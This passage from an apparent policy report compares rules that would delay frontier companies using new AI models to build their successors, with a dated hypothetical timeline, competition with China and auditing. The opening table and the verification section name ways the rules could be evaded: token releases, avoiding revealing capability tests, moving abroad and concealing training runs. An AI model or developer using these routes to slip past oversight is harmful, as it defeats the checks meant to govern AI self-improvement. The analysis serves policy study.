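| Patel's and Brinton's release-first rules | Use of a model in AI research | Every model the public cannot use | A token release of a heavily restricted version |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Human-level or higher capability, or the ability to disempower humanity | Models in training, in-house or released | Avoiding tests that would reveal the capability; moving abroad |

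According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic's staff had a first version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. A hypothetical company with a similar schedule spends $4 billion a year on AI research and finishes training a model on 1 February 2027. Its researchers start using the model that day, and the company announces and releases it to the public on 15 March. The next table assumes that the company files the model's fingerprint on 1 February and does no further training.

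| Rule | First day the model may help build its successor |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 February, after a review if the use is extensive |
| Company rule with reporting duties only | 1 February |
| annawang's wait | 11 February if the wait is 10 days; 2 May if it is 90 |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 15 February |
| Brinton's release-first rule | 15 March |
| Amodei's wait | 2 April if the wait is 60 days; 2 May if it is 90 |
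| Patel's release-first rule | 13 June |
| Nine-month rule | 1 November |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Never, if the model meets the definition |

Under the company rule, officials might learn about the model around 1 February if the law required the company to disclose major decisions. If it required only quarterly reports, officials might not learn about the model until the end of March, after the public had begun using it.

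Amodei's rule would prevent the model from contributing to its successor for all six weeks, though staff could use it for other work. With a 10-day wait, annawang's rule would block nearly all in-house use at first, then allow any use for the remaining 32 days. Patel's rule would penalise the company for keeping the model to itself. If it had released the model on 1 February, the 90 days would have ended on 2 May.

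The ban would have affected the company earliest. The pause on advanced development could have stopped the company from training the model even if the model did not meet the definition of superintelligence.

### Foreign competition

Opponents of any delay argue that Chinese companies would keep working while American ones waited. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead in raw capability. But the project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. They would have less to copy or steal if American progress slowed.

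By these figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days seems short enough to preserve the lead. The two-month delay to automated research is shorter than the lowest estimate of the lead. But a delay of up to five months to AI that can do most white-collar work could use up a four-month lead, unless Chinese progress slowed too. The estimates come from a group that favours slowing down.

Amodei accepts a short delay but rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his answer on China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese development and a lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would probably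 require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

Release-first rules raise a different concern because they would give Chinese developers earlier access to American models. Brinton expects the United States to keep its lead anyway.

Competition at home may be just as hard to restrain. One critic told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). This is a good objection to voluntary promises like Anthropic's 14 days, but a weaker one to a law, which would bind Musk's company too.

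### Verification

Auditors could check a company's spending fairly easily, since companies already keep accounts. They could also check a model's age or fingerprint. Under a waiting period, they would also have to judge what a model is doing, which is harder. If a model fixes a bug in software that the product team and the training team both use, it has arguably done both permitted and forbidden work. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice, but admits that safety research and capability research are often mixed together.

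It also proposes rules on how a company uses its computing power, which would not depend on what each model was doing. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it published. If the company used the 25% for capability research, it would have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would still have to check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on their data.

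Checks inside American companies are feasible, since some already plan to give outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's. Checking foreign companies is much harder. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Verdict. In-house use might be even harder to detect from outside, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments at different times of day.

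Researchers are developing tools to show what work a data centre's chips are doing, but *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) explains that these are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A treaty that let data centres keep running but restricted how companies used their newest models would need those tools, or inspectors inside the companies.
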